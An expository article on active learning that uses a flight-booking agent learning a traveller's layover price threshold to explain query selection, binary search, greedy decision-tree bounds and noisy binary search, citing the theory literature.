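# Active learning: when choosing questions teaches more than collecting data

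## Learning from data that arrives and learning by asking

Active learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics in which the learner has some control over the data it learns from. In passive learning, which is more common, examples come from a process the learner does not control, usually random sampling. An active learner chooses questions and learns from the answers. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, treats the advantage as a hypothesis to test, namely that a learner that can choose its data should perform better with less training.

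Active learning is most appealing when answers are much harder to get than the data they describe. Recorded speech is easy to collect, but Settles cites a report that marking the individual sounds can take 400 times as long as the recording, so one minute of audio can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours. Preferences are similar. A booking program can easily list flights, but only the traveller knows which one she prefers, and she will get tired of the questions.

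### A traveller and a layover

Suppose a software agent books flights for a traveller who dislikes layovers. She would pay between $0 and $1,024 extra to avoid one, but the agent does not know how much. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person whose preferences it is trying to learn and whom it can ask. A query is a question the agent asks her, such as whether she would pay $300 more for the direct flight. Every query uses up at least some of her patience.

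The agent also needs a hypothesis class, the set of candidate preferences it considers possible. The simplest class here has one candidate for each whole-dollar threshold, or about a thousand in total. If her threshold is $500, she accepts any surcharge up to $500 and refuses anything higher.

The error of a hypothesis is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on a case drawn from those the agent will face. Suppose her true threshold is $520 and surcharges are spread evenly across the $1,024 range. The $500 hypothesis is then wrong only for surcharges between $500 and $520, or about 2% of cases. If the airlines on her routes never charge more than $100 extra, the same hypothesis has no error, even though it is still $20 off.

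A single threshold also might not fit her. She might pay $200 when she travels alone and $600 when she has her children with her. If the best threshold in the class still gets 6% of offers wrong, the best-in-class error, written η, is 6%. An agent that settles on a threshold with 8% error has an excess error, written ε, of 2 percentage points. When some hypothesis fits perfectly, η is zero and the excess error equals the agent's error.

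Even a traveller with one stable threshold will waver close to it. The usual way to describe this, for choices between two options, is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a value v, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

VSNi, which publishes the statistics package Genstat, documents an equivalent form in which each option has a positive strength τ and A wins with probability τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B). The value v is the logarithm of τ. Adding the same constant to every value leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine a zero point.

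Suppose each $50 between the surcharge and the traveller's threshold counts as one unit of value. She then says yes half the time when the surcharge equals her threshold, 73% of the time when it is $50 below, and 95% of the time when it is $150 below. At $500 below, she refuses about once in 22,000 times. So most possible questions have a nearly certain answer, and her answers are unreliable only when the surcharge is close to her threshold, which is the number the agent wants to find.

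The Bradley–Terry model began in experimental design, and Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as its main areas of use. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments that lead to the model and adds a new one, that among models satisfying plausible constraints, it maximises an explicit measure of simplicity. This is a good reason to start with the model, but it isn't evidence that people's choices actually vary in the way the model assumes.

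### Passive, active and adaptive

Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, draw the line between passive and active learning formally. Number the questions X₁, X₂, … and their answers Y₁, Y₂, …. In passive sampling, the choice of each question is independent of the answers to all the others, so the learner could write out the whole list before hearing a single reply. In active sampling, the next question is a function of everything so far, with room for some randomness U:

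Xᵢ = hᵢ(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Under Castro and Nowak's definition, an agent that decides in advance to ask about $100, $200, $300 and so on is passive, even though it chose every question. In everyday usage, where active learning just means that the learner chooses, the same agent is active. The word "adaptive" removes the ambiguity. A plan is adaptive if each query may depend on earlier answers, so a list fixed in advance is not adaptive, whoever wrote it. The distinction matters because the largest gains in the theory require adaptivity, and a learner can choose its own questions without being adaptive.

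Statisticians developed adaptive plans before computer scientists did. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, recalls that statistical theory had until recently dealt only with samples whose size and composition the experimenter fixed beforehand, partly because people tended to consult the statistician after the experiment was over. The first departure was Dodge and Romig's scheme for factory inspection. An inspector draws a small sample from a batch, accepts the batch if there are few defects, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample only if the count falls in between. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended this to a decision after every item.

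Those methods adapt how much to sample. Robbins also wanted to adapt what to sample. In his example, two coins with unknown biases pay $1 for each head. One simple rule is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin, while a plan that ignores the results, such as alternating, can lose 50 cents. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins (2024) lists this problem, now called the multi-armed bandit, among the research areas he created.

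The gambler with two coins, though, cares about their biases only as a way to win money. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments meant to learn about the world, and used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much we can expect to learn from one. Later, in machine learning, Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989), in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, trained neural networks on examples from regions that earlier batches had left unknown. The same three researchers gave the method its standard form five years later.

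### Three ways to put a question

What a learner can ask about depends on where its questions come from, and Settles sorts the field into three settings.

Membership query synthesis, which Settles traces to work by Dana Angluin in 1988, is the freest form because the learner can invent any case to ask about. The agent can ask about a $437 surcharge even if no airline has ever charged it.

This is harmless for a price, but it can go badly with richer material. Settles recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters by having people label images that the learner had made up. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters and looked like no recognizable symbol, so people couldn't label them sensibly. Made-up questions work better when the answer comes from an experiment rather than a person. Settles also describes a "robot scientist" that designed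 and ran its own experiments on yeast. Its materials cost about a third as much as they would have if it had always run the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as if it had chosen experiments at random.

Selective sampling avoids the nonsense questions by asking only about items that occur in the world. Items arrive one at a time in a stream, and the learner either requests an answer for each one or skips it. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) split getting an example into two steps, drawing the item and then asking about it, and assume that drawing is easy. Their learner keeps track of the version space, which is the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer so far. If all of those hypotheses agree about a new item, its answer is already settled and the learner skips it. If any two disagree, the learner asks. For the traveller,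 the stream might be the fares that come up as she searches. Once she has said yes to $600, the agent can skip a $250 fare without asking.

In pool-based learning, the learner ranks every item in a collection by how useful its answer would be, then asks about the best one. The agent might hold ten thousand past itineraries and look through all of them before asking a question. Settles finds this the most common setting in applied work, while stream-based learning suits devices with little memory or processing power.

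He gives a small example with 2,000 Usenet posts about either baseball or hockey. A classifier that asked for labels on the posts it was least sure of reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels, compared with 73% for one that got labels on randomly chosen posts. This is one fairly easy task, and the gain comes early in training. Castro and Nowak complained that many practical methods of their day do very well on the first few labels but later fall behind, often ending up worse than passive learning.

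### The square-root law

To say how much asking can save, one needs to know how fast a learner improves without it. The familiar benchmark comes from averages.

Take n independent answers that all measure the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of σ around the true value. Because the answers are independent, their variances add, and the sum has a variance of nσ². The average is that sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves a variance of σ²/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and the truth, is the square root of that:

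standard error = σ/√n

Each answer in a yes-or-no poll has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the population that would say yes. Near an even split, the standard deviation σ is therefore about √0.25, or 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5 percentage points, with 100 respondents, and 0.5/√10,000, or half a point, with 10,000. Polling a hundred times as many people makes the estimate ten times as precise, and halving the error again requires four times as many people.

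A pollster can hardly escape this by choosing whom to call next. If all the answers are equally noisy and the pollster knows nothing that distinguishes one respondent from another, every call is equally informative, and the earlier replies give no reason to prefer anyone.

Robbins considered a problem with slightly more to decide, in which an experimenter divides n observations between two groups to estimate the difference between their averages. The variance of the estimate is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the groups' standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations. It is smallest when the observations are split in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂. If the groups are known to be equally noisy, the experimenter can choose an even split before collecting any data. When the noise levels are unequal and unknown, the experimenter has to learn the best split, and Robbins suggests taking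 a preliminary sample to estimate the ratio.

The gain is modest even then. If one group is three times as noisy as the other, his formula implies that the ideal split needs 20% fewer observations than an even one to reach the same precision. The saving never exceeds half, however unequal the noise. The error still falls as 1/√n, with a somewhat smaller constant.

So a large gain has to come instead from structure that lets one answer bear on many cases. One voter's reply implies almost nothing about the next voter's. But if the traveller answers without noise and says she would pay $600, she has also answered for every smaller surcharge, so about ten well-chosen questions can pick out one dollar amount from a thousand. The agent and the pollster both ask yes-or-no questions, but the agent's hypothesis class ties the answers together.

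The same structure helps the passive learner too, whose error can shrink faster than the square-root rate, and comparisons between the two often miss this. Suppose the agent cannot choose which surcharges to ask about, and the traveller gives noise-free answers about surcharges that come up at random. After n answers, her threshold lies between the highest surcharge she accepted and the lowest she refused. With n prices scattered over $1,024, neighbouring prices are about $1,024/n apart, and the gap around her threshold is about twice that on average, since a fixed point is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The gap is about $20 at n = 100 and about $2 at n = 1,000. Ten times the data gives ten times the precision, whereas estimating an average would take a hundred times the data for the same improvement.

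According to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, a passive learner needs roughly 1/ε answers to reach an error of ε when some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. Without that guarantee, the standard estimate is roughly d/ε² answers, where d measures how rich the hypothesis class is and equals 1 for thresholds. For thresholds, an error of 0.1% therefore takes about a thousand answers in the first case and a million in the second. Castro and Nowak likewise contrast the "usual" passive rate of 1/√n with fast rates that approach 1/n in favourable cases. If a thousand random answers would have been enough, comparing an active method with the million-answer estimate overstates the method's gain by a factor of a thousand.

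Even at the faster rate, a growing share of random questions is wasted. Cohn and his colleagues point out that a new example can teach the learner something only if it falls in the region where the remaining hypotheses make different predictions, and that this region shrinks as learning goes on. For the traveller, the region is the gap around her threshold. After 100 random surcharges, only about one new question in 50 lands in that gap. After 1,000, only about one in 500 does, so she could skip almost all of them without learning any less.

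## How one answer can rule out half the possibilities

Suppose the traveller never gives a wrong answer. Mistakes change the arithmetic a good deal, but the gain is easier to see without them. The agent wants to know her threshold to within $1, so it has to find which of 1,024 one-dollar bands contains it.

If n prices come up at random, the gap around her threshold averages about 2,048/(n + 1) dollars, twice the average spacing between neighboring prices. It therefore takes 2,047 random prices to bring the average gap down to $1. Even then, the gap is wider than $1 about 41% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 4,900 prices.

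An agent that chooses its prices but must list them all in advance does best by asking about every whole-dollar price from $1 to $1,023. These prices divide the range into 1,024 equal pieces, and any shorter list leaves a piece wider than $1.

An agent that can adapt starts in the middle, at $512. If her threshold is $520, she says yes, and the agent doesn't need to ask about anything below $512. It then asks about $768 (no), $640 (no), $576 (no), $544 (no), $528 (no), $520 (yes), $524 (no), $522 (no) and $521 (no). After ten questions, it knows that she would pay $520 but not $521.

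| Plan | Questions to get within $1 | Questions to get within 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random prices, on average | 2,047 | 204,799 |
| Even list fixed in advance | 1,023 | 102,399 |
| Adaptive halving | 10 | 17 |

Choosing the prices halves the number of questions needed, whatever precision the agent wants. Adapting each price to the earlier answers reduces the number by a further factor of about a hundred for a precision of $1, and about six thousand for one cent. After n questions, the remaining gap is 1,024/(n + 1) dollars with a fixed list and 1,024/2ⁿ dollars with halving.

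The agent can get most of this benefit without picking the prices itself. Suppose it sees 2,047 random prices one at a time and asks only about those that fall inside the gap left by its earlier answers, which is the selective sampling rule of Cohn and his colleagues. The nth price has about a 2 in n chance of falling in that gap. For a threshold near the middle of the range, these chances add up to about 15 questions, compared with 2,047 if the agent asked about every price.

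Adapting only between batches of questions can also save many questions. If the traveller prefers to answer in batches, the agent can send her 31 prices spaced $32 apart, then 31 more inside the band she points to, for a total of 62. Five batches of three questions each reduce the total to 15. For s hypotheses, *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) gives an r-round plan that costs at most r·s^(1/r)·log s times as much as the best fully adaptive plan, up to a constant factor. It also proves that for some problems, every r-round plan costs at least about s^(1/r)/r³ times as much as the best fully adaptive plan.

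### Any finite set of candidates

The same counting works for any finite hypothesis class H, whether or not it has anything to do with prices. Each yes-or-no answer splits the version space in two and eliminates one part. A plan of k questions can produce at most 2^k different strings of answers, and if two hypotheses lead to the same string, the agent can't tell them apart. So 2^k has to be at least |H|, the number of hypotheses, which gives

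k ≥ log₂|H|

For 1,024 price bands, this bound is 10 questions, so no plan can guarantee to need fewer questions than halving. For a million hypotheses, it is 20. The bound assumes that each question has two possible replies. A question with four possible replies can rule out as many hypotheses as two yes-or-no questions.

Many classes are infinite. A threshold, for example, can be any amount of money. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, makes them finite by collecting m cases without their answers and treating hypotheses that agree on all m cases as one. The number left depends on d, the measure of richness that is 1 for thresholds. This measure, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. Sauer's lemma limits the number of distinct hypotheses to about m^d. A thousand past fares reduce the infinitely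 many thresholds to 1,001, and ten questions then settle the answers for all thousand fares. In general, perfect halving would need about d·log₂ m answers, while a passive learner needs all m.

The natural way to aim for this is generalised binary search, which Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, lays out as a loop:

1. For each available question, count how many of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no.
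2. Ask the question with the most even split.
3. Eliminate the hypotheses that predicted the wrong answer, and repeat until one is left.

Step 2 picks the question x that minimises |Σ h(x)|, summed over every hypothesis h in the version space, where h(x) is +1 if h predicts yes to x and −1 if it predicts no.

For prices, an even split is always available. All the hypotheses predict yes to a surcharge of $0 and no to $1,024. If the agent raises the price a dollar at a time, the hypotheses switch from yes to no one by one, so at some price half of them have switched. Nowak extends this argument to classes with no natural order. The extension requires a set of questions on which every hypothesis gives a reasonable mix of yes and no, and a path between questions along which only a few hypotheses change their prediction at each step. When both conditions hold, generalised binary search finishes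 within a constant multiple of log₂|H|. For 1,024 thresholds, Nowak's theorem guarantees that 18 questions are enough, while halving takes 10.

### The best plan and the greedy plan

Generalised binary search is greedy because it looks only one question ahead. Measuring how far it falls short of the best possible plan requires defining that plan. Any adaptive plan can be drawn as a decision tree. The first question is at the root, each answer leads down a branch to the next question, and each leaf is a hypothesis. The number of questions on the path to a leaf is the number needed to identify that hypothesis. The best tree needs the fewest questions, either in the worst case or on average over a probability distribution π on the hypotheses.

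Finding that tree is hard because the value of a question depends on which questions will be useful after it. Nowak credits Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest with proving the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only as a power of its size. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, show that guaranteeing a plan within a factor of c·log|H| of the optimum, for some constant c, is also NP-hard in general, even when every answer is correct. They start from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Here the items are the false hypotheses, and each question covers those that its answer eliminates.

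The greedy plan comes close to that limit. Price and Zhou explain this by supposing that some plan always identifies the truth within m questions. Let V be the current version space, and let r be the largest fraction of V that any question is certain to eliminate, whichever answer comes back. Suppose every answer in the m-question plan agrees with the majority of V. Each answer then eliminates at most a fraction r of V, so at least 1 − mr of V survives. But the plan must end with a single hypothesis, so mr must be at least 1 − 1/|V|, which is at least a half. So some question is certain to eliminate at least 1/(2m) of the version space, and the greedy plan always asks one at least that good. After about 2m·ln|H| questions, only one hypothesis is left.

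Dasgupta proved the corresponding result for average cost, which is harder because a plan that is short on average may still be long for some hypotheses. If the best tree needs Q* questions on average, the greedy tree needs at most

4·Q*·ln(1/min π(h))

where min π(h) is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. If all hypotheses are equally likely, this is 4·ln|H| times the optimum, or about 28 times for 1,024 of them. That's very loose for the traveller, since the greedy plan is optimal there, but it holds for every class, including those where nobody knows the best plan.

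Dasgupta also describes how the greedy plan can do badly. The hypotheses might form several tight clusters, each easy to search once the agent knows which one it is in. The best plan finds the right cluster first, but the questions that do this might eliminate few hypotheses early on, so the greedy plan skips them. Dasgupta constructs cases with equally likely hypotheses where the greedy plan needs about log n/log log n times as many questions as the best plan. The gap can be much larger when some hypotheses are far more likely than others. In one family of 2n + 1 hypotheses, the best plan averages fewer than three questions and the greedy plan at least n/2, which is fifty when there are 201 hypotheses. For equally likely hypotheses, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) show in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* that the worst-case factor is about log n/log C,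 where C is the average number of questions the best plan needs. This factor is smaller when even the best plan needs many questions.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, place the greedy guarantee in a more general theory. They call a problem adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of an action never rises as more observations come in. It is an adaptive form of diminishing returns. To see that eliminating hypotheses has this property, let a be the probability of the remaining hypotheses that predict yes to a question, and b the probability of those that predict no. The expected amount that the question eliminates is

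2ab/(a + b)

If 100 equally likely hypotheses remain, a question that splits them evenly eliminates 50 on average, and one that splits them 1 against 99 eliminates about 2. This average never rises when either side of the split shrinks, so a question can't gain value as the version space shrinks. That is why choosing questions by looking only one step ahead is fairly safe.

The theory also covers cases where some questions are more burdensome than others. If a question about a hypothetical trip to Peru annoys the traveller three times as much as one about next week's flight, the agent should divide each question's expected benefit by the annoyance it causes and ask the one with the highest ratio.

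Golovin and Krause first claimed a guarantee with a factor of ln(Q/η) + 1, where Q is the total benefit required and η is the smallest shortfall that can remain before the goal is reached. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, challenged the proof, and the corrected version squares the factor. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed the square under a slightly narrower definition, but multiplied the original factor by 4. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the squared factor is about 63 and the 2022 factor is about 32.

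Sometimes no single question eliminates much of the version space, but a few together would. The algorithm in Szyfelbein's *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) therefore chooses questions in groups. It looks for a low-cost group that would break the version space into small enough pieces, asks its questions until the version space has shrunk to that size, and then starts again. The plan's worst-case cost is less than 3.65·log₂ n times the optimum, and its average cost is less than 7.3·log₂ n times the optimum. Dasgupta's factor for equally likely hypotheses is smaller, about 2.8·log₂ n, but Szyfelbein's plan meets both guarantees at once and allows questions to have unequal costs.

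### When every question has a lopsided split

All of these guarantees compare a plan with the best available one, but sometimes even the best plan is very poor. Suppose the agent knows that the traveller is happy to change planes at any of 1,000 airports, with at most one exception. The base hypothesis is that there is no exception. In each of the 1,000 alternatives, a different airport is the exception.

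The counting bound for 1,001 hypotheses is 10 questions. But if the agent can ask about only one airport at a time, each question separates just one hypothesis from the rest of the version space. A yes to Oslo eliminates the hypothesis that Oslo is the exception and leaves the other 999 possible exceptions. If the traveller has no exception, the agent needs all 1,000 answers to be sure. If she has one and it is equally likely to be any of the airports, finding it takes about 500 questions on average. Adapting the questions to earlier answers doesn't help here, except that the agent can stop when it hears a no. The same structure appears in arguments about AI systems that behave as intended everywhere except in one rare situation.

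But if she uses all the airports equally often, an agent that assumes there is no exception is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The 1,000 questions are necessary only if the agent needs a smaller error than that, or if the exception is important despite being rare. For example, she might have a good reason never to go back to one particular city.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives examples in which each exception is just large enough to break the error target, including one that uses intervals. Suppose the traveller will depart only within one window of the day, and the agent doesn't know when it starts or ends. If the window is six hours long, about four random questions will turn up an acceptable time. Two binary searches then find the ends of the window, each taking at most 11 questions to get within a minute. But if the window might be only 15 minutes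 long, the day contains 96 separate places for it. Each refusal rules out just one of them, and a refusal at 9:00 doesn't help the agent choose between trying 14:00 and 20:00 next.

The other example is about linear separators, rules that draw a straight line through the cases and predict yes on one side and no on the other. The cases all lie on the edge of a circle. A line through the middle is easy to find. The agent asks about random cases until it has one yes and one no, then uses two binary searches to find where the line crosses the edge. But a line can also cut off a small slice containing only a fraction ε of the cases. About 1/ε such slices fit around the edge without overlapping, and the agent needs about 1/ε questions to distinguish them from the hypothesis that there is no slice, which is about as many as passive learning needs.

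If the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the separator has to pass through the centre, Dasgupta cites results showing that about d·log(d/ε) answers are enough, where a passive learner needs about d/ε. Allowing the separator to miss the centre removes this guarantee, even in two dimensions.

Dasgupta identifies what the bad situations have in common. The distance between two hypotheses is the fraction of cases on which they disagree. Suppose a base hypothesis h₀ has N rivals, each more than ε away from it, and at most one rival disagrees with h₀ on any given case. An answer that agrees with h₀ then rules out at most one rival, so for some of these hypotheses, any learner needs at least N answers to reach an error of ε, however many unanswered cases it can look through. Dasgupta pictures this as a star, with h₀ at the centre and a spoke leading to each rival.

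Thresholds never form a large star because their disagreements overlap. A $500 threshold disagrees with a $550 threshold about surcharges between $500 and $550, and with a $600 threshold about those same surcharges and the ones between $550 and $600. A refusal at $520 therefore eliminates both higher thresholds, along with every other threshold from $520 up. At most two thresholds can disagree with the $500 threshold on separate cases, one higher and one lower.

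Dasgupta's splitting index, ρ, measures where a problem falls in the range between thresholds and stars. The learner has to rule out at least one hypothesis from every pair that are more than ε apart, because it can't safely stop while both are still possible. A question ρ-splits a set of these pairs if either answer would remove at least a fraction ρ of them. Learning takes roughly between 1/ρ and d/ρ answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For thresholds ρ is 1/2, and for the stars in Dasgupta's examples it is about ε.

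Even when the worst case requires many questions, the average over possible truths is sometimes small. With m cases on the circle, some lines require all m answers, but Dasgupta shows that a line chosen at random from the distinct possibilities takes only about log m on average, because most lines cut off a large arc. But if the traveller refuses exactly two of m airports and every pair is equally likely, any plan still needs at least m/8 questions on average.

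### Better questions and weaker goals

The airport problem is hard because the agent is limited in what it can ask. If it could ask "Is there any airport in this half of the list that you would refuse?", it could halve the hypotheses each time and finish in 10 questions. Nowak makes the same point about non-overlapping intervals. Finding the right one among N takes a number of questions proportional to N if each question is about a single point, but about log₂ N if the learner can ask about whole regions.

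The agent still has to find the questions that rule out the most hypotheses. Price and Zhou describe a class of N hypotheses in which N of the available questions each test for a single hypothesis, while another log₂ N questions each give one binary digit of the true hypothesis's number. With N = 1,024, a rule that picks at random among the questions on which hypotheses still disagree will probably ask dozens of the single-hypothesis questions before it reaches a digit question. Generalised binary search asks only the digit questions and finishes in 10. The random rule needed only five extra questions to find a single threshold, but here it loses most of the gain.

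A learner can sometimes do better by asking about other cases. In the circle example, Dasgupta adds a small proportion τ of cases from a second circle, placed so that every troublesome separator cuts it in half. The learner uses binary search on the second circle to find roughly where to look on the first, then does another binary search there. This takes about log(1/ε) answers in total, but the learner may have to look through about 1/τ unanswered cases to find the ones it needs.

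Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, object that these lower bounds include the questions needed to verify that a hypothesis is good, not just those needed to find it. In the interval example, a learner can assume that no departure time is acceptable until it hears a yes. If the traveller really would reject every time, the learner is right before it asks anything, and the 1/ε questions only prove it. If her window takes up a fraction w of the day, finding it takes about 1/w questions, and the number of further questions grows only with log(1/ε). Balcan and her colleagues prove that for any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of answers needed to find a good hypothesis grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε approaches zero.

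This corrects the claim that active learning doesn't help with such classes, but the result only describes the limit. A 15-minute window still takes about 96 random questions to find, and if an agent wants an error of about 1%, nearly all its effort goes into those questions. The agent also doesn't know w, so after 50 refusals it can't tell whether the traveller has a narrow window or none at all. It may already have the right answer and still have no good reason to stop asking.

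## What noisy answers do to the advantage

Halving is fast because each answer permanently eliminates half of the remaining candidates, but for the same reason it can't recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the traveller answers each question wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the price, and her mistakes are independent. All ten of her answers are then correct only 11% of the time. If her threshold is $520 and she refuses $512 by mistake, the agent never asks about a higher price again. If her other nine answers are correct, it concludes that her threshold is $511.

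The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Fifteen repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 0.4%, so ten halvings succeed about 96% of the time but take 150 questions. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, explain why the number of questions grows faster than the number of steps. One wrong step ruins the result, so each step in a search of log₂ n steps needs an error rate of about 1/log n or less. Repeating questions enough to reach that rate multiplies the total by a further factor of log log n.

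### Shifting belief instead of eliminating candidates

Probabilistic bisection assigns a probability to every possible threshold and updates those probabilities after each answer, never ruling a price out. Michael Horstein devised the method for a communication problem described in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015). A sender wants to transmit a number over a channel that garbles some of the bits, and can see what the receiver got. At each step, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs. As Nowak notes, this is equivalent to learning a threshold from noisy answers. The traveller corresponds to the sender, her threshold to the number, and her mistakes to the garbled bits.

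Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set the method out as a loop, where p is the chance that an answer is correct:

1. Find the median of the current belief, the price that the threshold is equally likely to be above or below.
2. Ask about that price.
3. Multiply the belief on the side the answer favours by 2p, and the belief on the other side by 2(1 − p).
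4. Repeat.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. With a 20% error rate, the two factors are 1.6 and 0.4.

The agent starts with its belief spread evenly from $0 to $1,024 and asks about $512. The traveller says yes, so the belief above $512 rises from 50% to 80%. The agent next asks about the new median, $704, whereas plain halving would have asked about $768. She says no to $704, and the median drops to $584. She then mistakenly says yes to $584, although her threshold is $520. Plain halving would rule out everything below $584, but the agent keeps 20% of its belief there and asks about $659 next. She correctly says no to $659 and then $612, which brings the median back to $579.

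Castro and Nowak reported that this procedure seemed to work extremely well in practice, but they knew of no guarantee on how fast its error falls. Burnashev and Zigangirov had avoided this difficulty in 1974 by allowing questions only at grid points. The median usually falls between two of these points. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes how their algorithm chooses between the two at random, with probabilities set so that the average question equals the median. If the median is $704.25 and the grid is in whole dollars, the agent asks about $704 three times out of four and about $705 otherwise.

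Their bound on the chance of ending in the wrong band, out of N bands, is

N × (½ + √(p(1 − p)))ⁿ

after n answers. For 1,024 bands and a 20% error rate, this is 1,024 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 95 questions. Finer bands raise the requirement only slowly, because the bound shrinks by a tenth with every answer.

### How much a noisy answer can carry

Shannon's theory of communication gives a floor under any method. At the median, yes and no are equally likely, so hearing the answer resolves one bit of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty is about the threshold, and the rest is about whether the traveller made a mistake. If she errs with probability q, the mistake accounts for

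H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. At q = 0.2 this is 0.722, leaving at most 0.278 bits about her threshold. A different question can't improve on that, since a yes-or-no answer never has more than one bit of uncertainty in the first place. Finding one band among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the agent needs at least 10/0.278, or about 36, answers.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 10 bits, about |
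|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 1,384 |

So a fixed error rate multiplies the number of answers needed without changing how that number grows with precision. To go from a precision of $1 to one cent, an agent working at this limit needs about 24 more answers at a 20% error rate. The passive learner's error still falls only as 1/n, as Castro and Nowak show, so it needs about a hundred times as many answers for the same improvement. Nowak extended the method beyond thresholds by lowering the weight of hypotheses that disagree with an answer, instead of eliminating them as generalised binary search does. Where generalised binary search works well without noise, the extended method also needs a number of questions proportional to log|H|.

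The floor of 36 applies to an agent that has to be right almost every time. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) point out that an agent allowed to fail 5% of the time can lower its average number of questions by nearly 5% if, in about one search in twenty, it asks nothing and gives a wrong answer. They call this algorithm "Silly" and prove that no other algorithm can save much more.

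Known methods come fairly close to the floor. By the formula that Gretta and Price credit to Burnashev and Zigangirov, a search that may stop early needs, on average, no more than

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂(p/(1 − p))) / (1 − H(q))

questions to fail with probability at most δ. For the traveller and δ = 5%, that is about 59, against 150 for plain repetition.

Extra confidence takes few additional answers. To be sure of a $1 band, the agent has to check its two edges, and at a 20% error rate each net answer in favour of a hypothesis multiplies its odds by four. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed, which works out at about 5.5 more for each tenfold reduction in the chance of failure. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the person answering remembers her last answer and repeats it, asking again adds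 no information.

### Answers that waver near the threshold

A fixed error rate describes most people poorly, because they waver mainly near their threshold, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where the chance of a misleading result rises sharply near that dose.

Karp and Kleinberg's model allows for this. They imagine a row of n coins whose unknown chances of heads never fall from one coin to the next. Here each coin stands for a price, and heads is a refusal. The task is to find two neighbouring coins between which the chance of heads crosses one half, or comes within ε of it. They prove that this takes a number of flips proportional to (log n)/ε², and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. One application they suggest is finding the highest price that still brings in a given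 volume of sales.

Constant factors can be enormous, though. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms would beat plain repetition only with more than 10^(10^11) coins. Their method uses most of its flips on probabilistic bisection, then chooses among the places the search has visited, because the search lingers where the coins are nearly fair. In their experiments with ε = 0.1, it beat repetition with about a thousand coins or more, and with a billion coins, repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips.

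The ε in this result is a difference in probability, but the agent needs to find the threshold in dollars. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a scale s of $50, the traveller's chance of saying yes is within 10 percentage points of even when the price is within $20 of her threshold, and within half a point when the price is within $1. The number of questions grows as 1/ε², so improving the precision from $20 to $1 takes about 400 times as many. The log n term still reflects the speed of halving, but the 1/ε² factor is now much larger.

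### The information in one answer

The Bradley-Terry model lets us work out exactly how much each question is worth. If θ is the traveller's threshold, her chance of accepting a surcharge of x is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((x − θ)/s))

When θ rises by a dollar, p rises by about p(1 − p)/s. If the agent asks about the same price m times, it can estimate p with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. To turn an error in p into an error in dollars, divide by the slope, which means dividing the variance by the slope squared. The variance of the estimated threshold is therefore s²/(m·p(1 − p)). Its inverse, for a single answer, is the Fisher information:

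I(x) = p(1 − p)/s²

Information from independent answers adds up, and with enough answers the best achievable standard error is one over the square root of the total.

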